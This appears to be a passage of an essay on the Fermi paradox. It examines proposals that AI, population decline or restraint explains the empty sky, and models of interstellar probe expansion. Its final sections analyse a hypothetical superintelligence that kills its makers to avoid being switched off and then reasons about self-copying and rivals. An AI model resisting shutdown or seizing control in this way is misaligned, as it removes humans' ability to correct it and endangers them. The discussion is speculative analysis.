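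Vallstrom applies similar reasoning to backups. If each independent copy has a 50% chance of securing some outcome, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% with two copies and 99.9% with ten. A second copy is therefore very valuable, while a thousandth adds almost nothing. The second copy is more likely to be independent of the first if it is far away.

The evidence for diminishing returns also comes mostly from people, who can enjoy only so much. An AI whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would value the billionth star as highly as the first.

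Cooperative AIs could still settle other stars together, since most stars may have no inhabitants to be considerate toward. Evolution might even work against Vallstrom's conclusion. Selection may favor AIs that share where they live close together, but at the edge of settled space it favors those that move on, because their copies reach the empty systems first.

Vallstrom correctly argues that colonization cannot remain exponential, because every colonist takes up space. If colonists have a fixed top speed, the volume they occupy can grow no faster than the cube of the elapsed time. But this limit does not slow the frontier, whose speed determines how long it takes to cross the Galaxy. Vallstrom also appends an algorithm for colonizing a galaxy quickly.

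### Shrinking populations and machines that stop

In Dougan's proposal, civilizations end without a catastrophe. A human population holds steady if women average about 2.1 children. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and Dougan extrapolates it to 1.35 in the 2200s. Each generation would then be about 64% as large as the last. In his forecast, the world's population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to 1 billion by 2300 and reaches 10,000 around the year 3000. If women averaged 0.6 children, the population would reach 10,000 in 2434.

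He sees no reason why other intelligent species should escape this decline. They would have few predators, keep their infants alive, invent contraception and grow rich enough that raising children competes with other ways to spend their lives. He argues that AI makes the decline harder to reverse because machines replace the missing workers and keep life comfortable, so hardship never pushes people back toward larger families.

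The forecast uses a single average birth rate for a whole species. Suppose 10 million people, a thousandth of a world population of 10 billion, kept averaging three children per woman while everyone else averaged 1.35. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the first group would number about 350 million and everyone else's descendants about 120 million. Dougan answers hopes of recovery by saying that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate. But that record covers only a few generations of one species, and his filter has to work on every group in every species.

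Depopulation would also be slow. A billion people would still be alive in 2300 under his main forecast, and Ivliev expects humanity could have self-extending industry in space by the early 2200s. Depopulation would therefore come too late to stop the machines from leaving, so the silence depends on what the machines do.

Dougan argues that machines will never become conscious and that they will remain tools, which will stop operating when the last human dies. He cites the Great Silence as evidence, reasoning that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonizing the universe.

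The silence is evidence about consciousness only if many civilizations have built advanced machines, conscious machines tend to expand, and their expansion is easy to see. Dougan establishes none of these conditions. If life almost never begins, there have been no alien machines, and the sky would look empty whether or not machines can become conscious. Conscious machines might also prefer to stay where they are.

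A lack of consciousness would not explain why no machines expand either, because expansion requires replication, not consciousness. Computer worms copy themselves across networks, and few people think they are conscious. A probe would need to reach another star, find materials and build a copy of itself, and software could direct all of this without being conscious. Anyone who infers from an empty sky that machines cannot become conscious could infer by the same reasoning that they cannot replicate.

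Another problem with the claim that tools stop when their users die is that machines have to do more of the work as the population shrinks, including repairing and replacing other machines. With only 10,000 people left, a modern economy would have to run almost entirely without human labor. Its designers might have arranged for it to shut down when nobody remained, but the death of the last user would not by itself stop the machines. The explanation would also fail if even one self-replicating probe, launched centuries earlier, kept replicating regardless of events at home.

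### Ivliev's threshold

Ivliev calls the decisive step "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry". A civilization reaches it when AI and robots can maintain and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. They must be able to plan without supervision, build and repair equipment, process local ice and metals, make at least some critical parts, keep computers running for centuries, and send probes to nearby stars with a reasonable chance of arrival.

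This is far less than a Type II civilization needs. It does not require perfect self-replication, since machines could scavenge, carry spare parts and copy only some of their components. Ivliev roughly extrapolates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from the threshold. He points to early steps such as the satellite SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, which carries about 120 kilowatts of computing and is the first design for a planned constellation of up to a million satellites. But no human system can yet repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth.

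Past the threshold, interstellar probes become very cheap. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

½mv² = ½ × 10 × (3 × 10⁶)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

Humanity uses this much energy in about two seconds. The figure leaves out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down, which a probe must do before it can build anything. But even a total a million times larger would be less than a month of humanity's present energy use. The harder engineering problem is to fit the beginnings of an industry into 10 kilograms.

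At 1% of light speed, a probe travels 100 light years in 10,000 years and crosses the Galaxy in 10 million. Ivliev imagines a civilization that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every star within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local materials, there will be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

He describes this as bounded growth and assumes that the civilization could still shut down any of its probes. That is doubtful, because an order to stop would take 30,000 years to reach a probe 30,000 light years away, and the probe would have to recognize the order and carry it out after many generations of copying.

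### Backups as insurance

Cheap probes would matter little if nobody had a reason to send them. Ivliev's main reason is insurance, and he gives a condition for when it is worth buying:

pV > c

V is the long-term value that a civilization places on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage. The probability p is the chance, per billion years, that a catastrophe at home would end the civilization or set it back to the beginning if it had no backup elsewhere. The backups use a fraction c of the civilization's total energy budget. V needs the same units for the comparison to make sense, so V = 1 means that survival is worth as much as the whole budget.

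At humanity's present energy use, c would be about 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the kinetic energy of one probe a year. If V is 1 and p is only 1%, pV is about 140,000 times c.

This is also Ivliev's reply to Popov. He agrees that a rational AI might turn down crewed voyages made for glory, but argues that a small archive around another star would be insurance rather than empire-building. Probes could also study living worlds up close, or carry genomes and embryos that machines might later use to restore a biosphere. The motive predates AI, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, already regarded spreading life through space as a duty.

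Ivliev responds similarly to authors who expect machines to stay home. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis of 2012, advanced civilizations move toward denser and more efficient computation instead of spreading out. In the aestivation hypothesis of Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, they stay dormant until the universe is colder and each unit of energy allows more computation. Ivliev argues that either kind of civilization could use almost all its resources at home and still make a few backups, and that it would refuse only if it faced no risk at all or placed no value on its long-term future.

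That is too strong, because the condition counts the energy that backups cost but not the danger they bring. Over millions of years, machines around another star might change their goals and return as rivals. They might also draw the attention of deadly probes. If r is the probability, over the same period, that the backups themselves cause a catastrophe, the condition becomes

(p − r)V > c

Since c is close to zero, the decision then depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than r. A rational AI could judge that distant copies of itself were the worst threat it would ever face, and cheaper probes would not change its decision. Ivliev recognizes the danger of uncontrolled copying and proposes strict limits on it, or probes that do not copy themselves at all. Either measure would lower r, though perhaps not for every civilization.

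### Why Ivliev thinks nobody nearby crossed the threshold

Ivliev accepts Garrett's warning that AI may end civilizations, but he places the decisive step later, at self-extending industry rather than at ASI. A civilization could therefore survive the invention of ASI and still fail, for instance if it could not govern its technology or sustain its industry away from home. Such failures would leave few machines able to spread, so the visibility objection is much weaker in these cases.

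Ivliev considers four explanations for why we have found no probes from civilizations that succeed. No such civilization may have arisen close enough to reach us, they may spread much more thinly than his estimates suggest, their probes may be here undetected, or some social or ethical rule may stop every one of them from sending any. He prefers the first explanation because it does not require many independent civilizations to behave alike.

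Ivliev concludes only that something prevents civilizations from crossing the threshold near us, and does not identify the cause. He acknowledges that his hypothesis is compatible with life or intelligence being rare, in which case AI may have played no part.

### Restraint without exceptions

Popov's and Vallstrom's proposals work only if every civilization, and every faction within it, refrains from expanding for as long as it exists. Ivliev raises this objection against Popov specifically. Civilizations may have different values, so even if most refuse to expand, a few may want backups or want to study other planets up close. Just one of these could seed a large region within a few million years.

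Sotos's formula for engineered plagues also applies to launching self-replicating probes, because a single launch by one group, like a single release of a plague, may be impossible to undo. If each civilization has 1,000 groups that could launch a probe, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, half of all civilizations would launch one within about 700,000 years. After 100 million years, practically every civilization that still existed would have done so.

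An all-powerful AI is the best answer to this, because if it made every decision and never changed its goals, the yearly chance of a launch might be zero. But it would have to prevent everyone else's launches, which takes much more than having no interest in empire. The same kind of AI would also have to take control in every civilization.

In *Fermi Paradox versus Problem of Induction*, Re (2024) treats "culture-independence" as an especially important criterion for ranking answers to the paradox. Dougan's filter does poorly by this criterion because it depends on what a species would rather do than raise children. Popov's does somewhat better because every complex civilization may need AI to manage its affairs, though each would still give the AI its own goals. A danger that comes from distance, such as being unable to supervise machines thousands of light years away, depends least on culture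 and so is the most promising basis for restraint, although none of the three authors relies on it.

However, a single launch fills a region only if the settlements it founds keep founding more. Ivliev cites Geoffrey Landis's 1998 percolation model, in which limited travel ranges and differing cultural choices can leave large parts of the Galaxy empty. If each settlement founds an average of 0.9 others, the expansion ends after about ten settlements in all. At an average of 1.1, it may die out early by chance, but otherwise it can continue indefinitely.

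Restraint would then only need to be common, not universal. This argument is stronger for living settlers, who may lose interest after a few generations, than for machines that run the same instructions at every stop. If settlements differ and pass on their habits, selection will again favor those most inclined to expand, and their average tendency to expand will tend to rise.

### What quiet expansion does to the visibility objection

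Ivliev's argument weakens the case that every advanced civilization stays home, but it also makes it more plausible that we could have missed an expansion. He expects probes to be small, sleep for long periods, communicate rarely and keep away from living worlds. Limits on copying would keep their numbers down. Such machines could be spread throughout the Galaxy without any waste-heat survey detecting them.

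This matters for models in which seeing nothing conspicuous implies that nothing is expanding. In their 2021 model of "grabby aliens", Hanson and three colleagues assume that expanding civilizations visibly change the regions they occupy. Ivliev accepts the model's limits on the number of such civilizations but objects to its assumption about visibility. If expansion is usually quiet, seeing no frontier is only weak evidence that nothing is spreading.

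Even machines that never copy themselves could have reached us. At Garrett's rate, there has been about one civilization for every 1,000 stars, or about ten within 100 light years of the Sun if they were evenly spread. If each had sent one probe to every star within that distance, the Solar System would have received about ten. These probes could be lying dormant on asteroids, and much of the Solar System remains unsearched (Centauri Dreams, 2026).

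Ivliev treats the lack of known probes as evidence for his conclusion, but that evidence is weaker if, as he expects, the probes would be quiet. If past searches had a 1% chance of finding a dormant probe, their failure to find one lowers the odds that one exists by only 1%. His preference for an empty neighborhood therefore rests more on simplicity than on observation.

He could also argue that quietness, like staying home, would have to be nearly universal. Civilizations with different values are unlikely to all stay home, and those that expand are unlikely to all remain inconspicuous. A few would presumably enclose stars on a large scale. The infrared surveys have found no galaxy with most of its stars enclosed, so quiet expansion is a much better explanation if expanding civilizations are rare than if every galaxy has had millions.

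If machines spread quietly, AI could be the Great Filter even though we see no surviving machines. But as with Garrett's undetectable machines, the silence would then not be evidence that they had killed their makers.

### An ASI that has killed its makers

Ivliev has in mind civilizations that survive their own AI, but most of his reasoning also applies to an ASI that killed its makers. V would then be the value the ASI placed on its own survival, or on whatever goal required it to survive. If it killed its makers to avoid being switched off, V is evidently high. An impact, a software fault or a rival from another star could still destroy it, so p is not zero. The cost of a probe is the same as before.

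The ASI might not care about preserving living things, but it would have reasons to store backup copies, build spare computers and keep its options open, and it would have time to do so. A Sun-like star shines steadily for about 10 billion years, so an ASI that outlived its makers by billions of years would eventually need to leave such a star or find a way to do without it.

Ivliev expects careful civilizations to stay quiet partly because they would avoid disturbing biospheres and use no more resources than they need. These reasons would not apply to an ASI that wiped out its makers for their energy and living space, as in one of Garrett's scenarios, because it has already done the opposite on its own planet. Such a machine is more likely than Ivliev's cautious civilizations to expand conspicuously, so in its case his argument mostly strengthens the visibility objection.

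The danger of creating rivals remains the best reason for such an ASI to stay home. With its makers gone, it may have no competitors within reach, and every distant copy would be a possible competitor that it could not supervise. This reason could apply to many ASIs, whatever their goals. Such an ASI would still want to watch for rivals elsewhere, but it could do some of that with telescopes or with simple probes that could not think or copy themselves. The sky would stay empty only if practically every ASI decided that these precautions were enough and that it should never leave home.

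Alternatively, the AI could fail before it crosses Ivliev's threshold. Garrett's war scenario could work this way, but his virus scenario probably could not, because an ASI that could run factories without people would already have much of what it needed to begin building in space.
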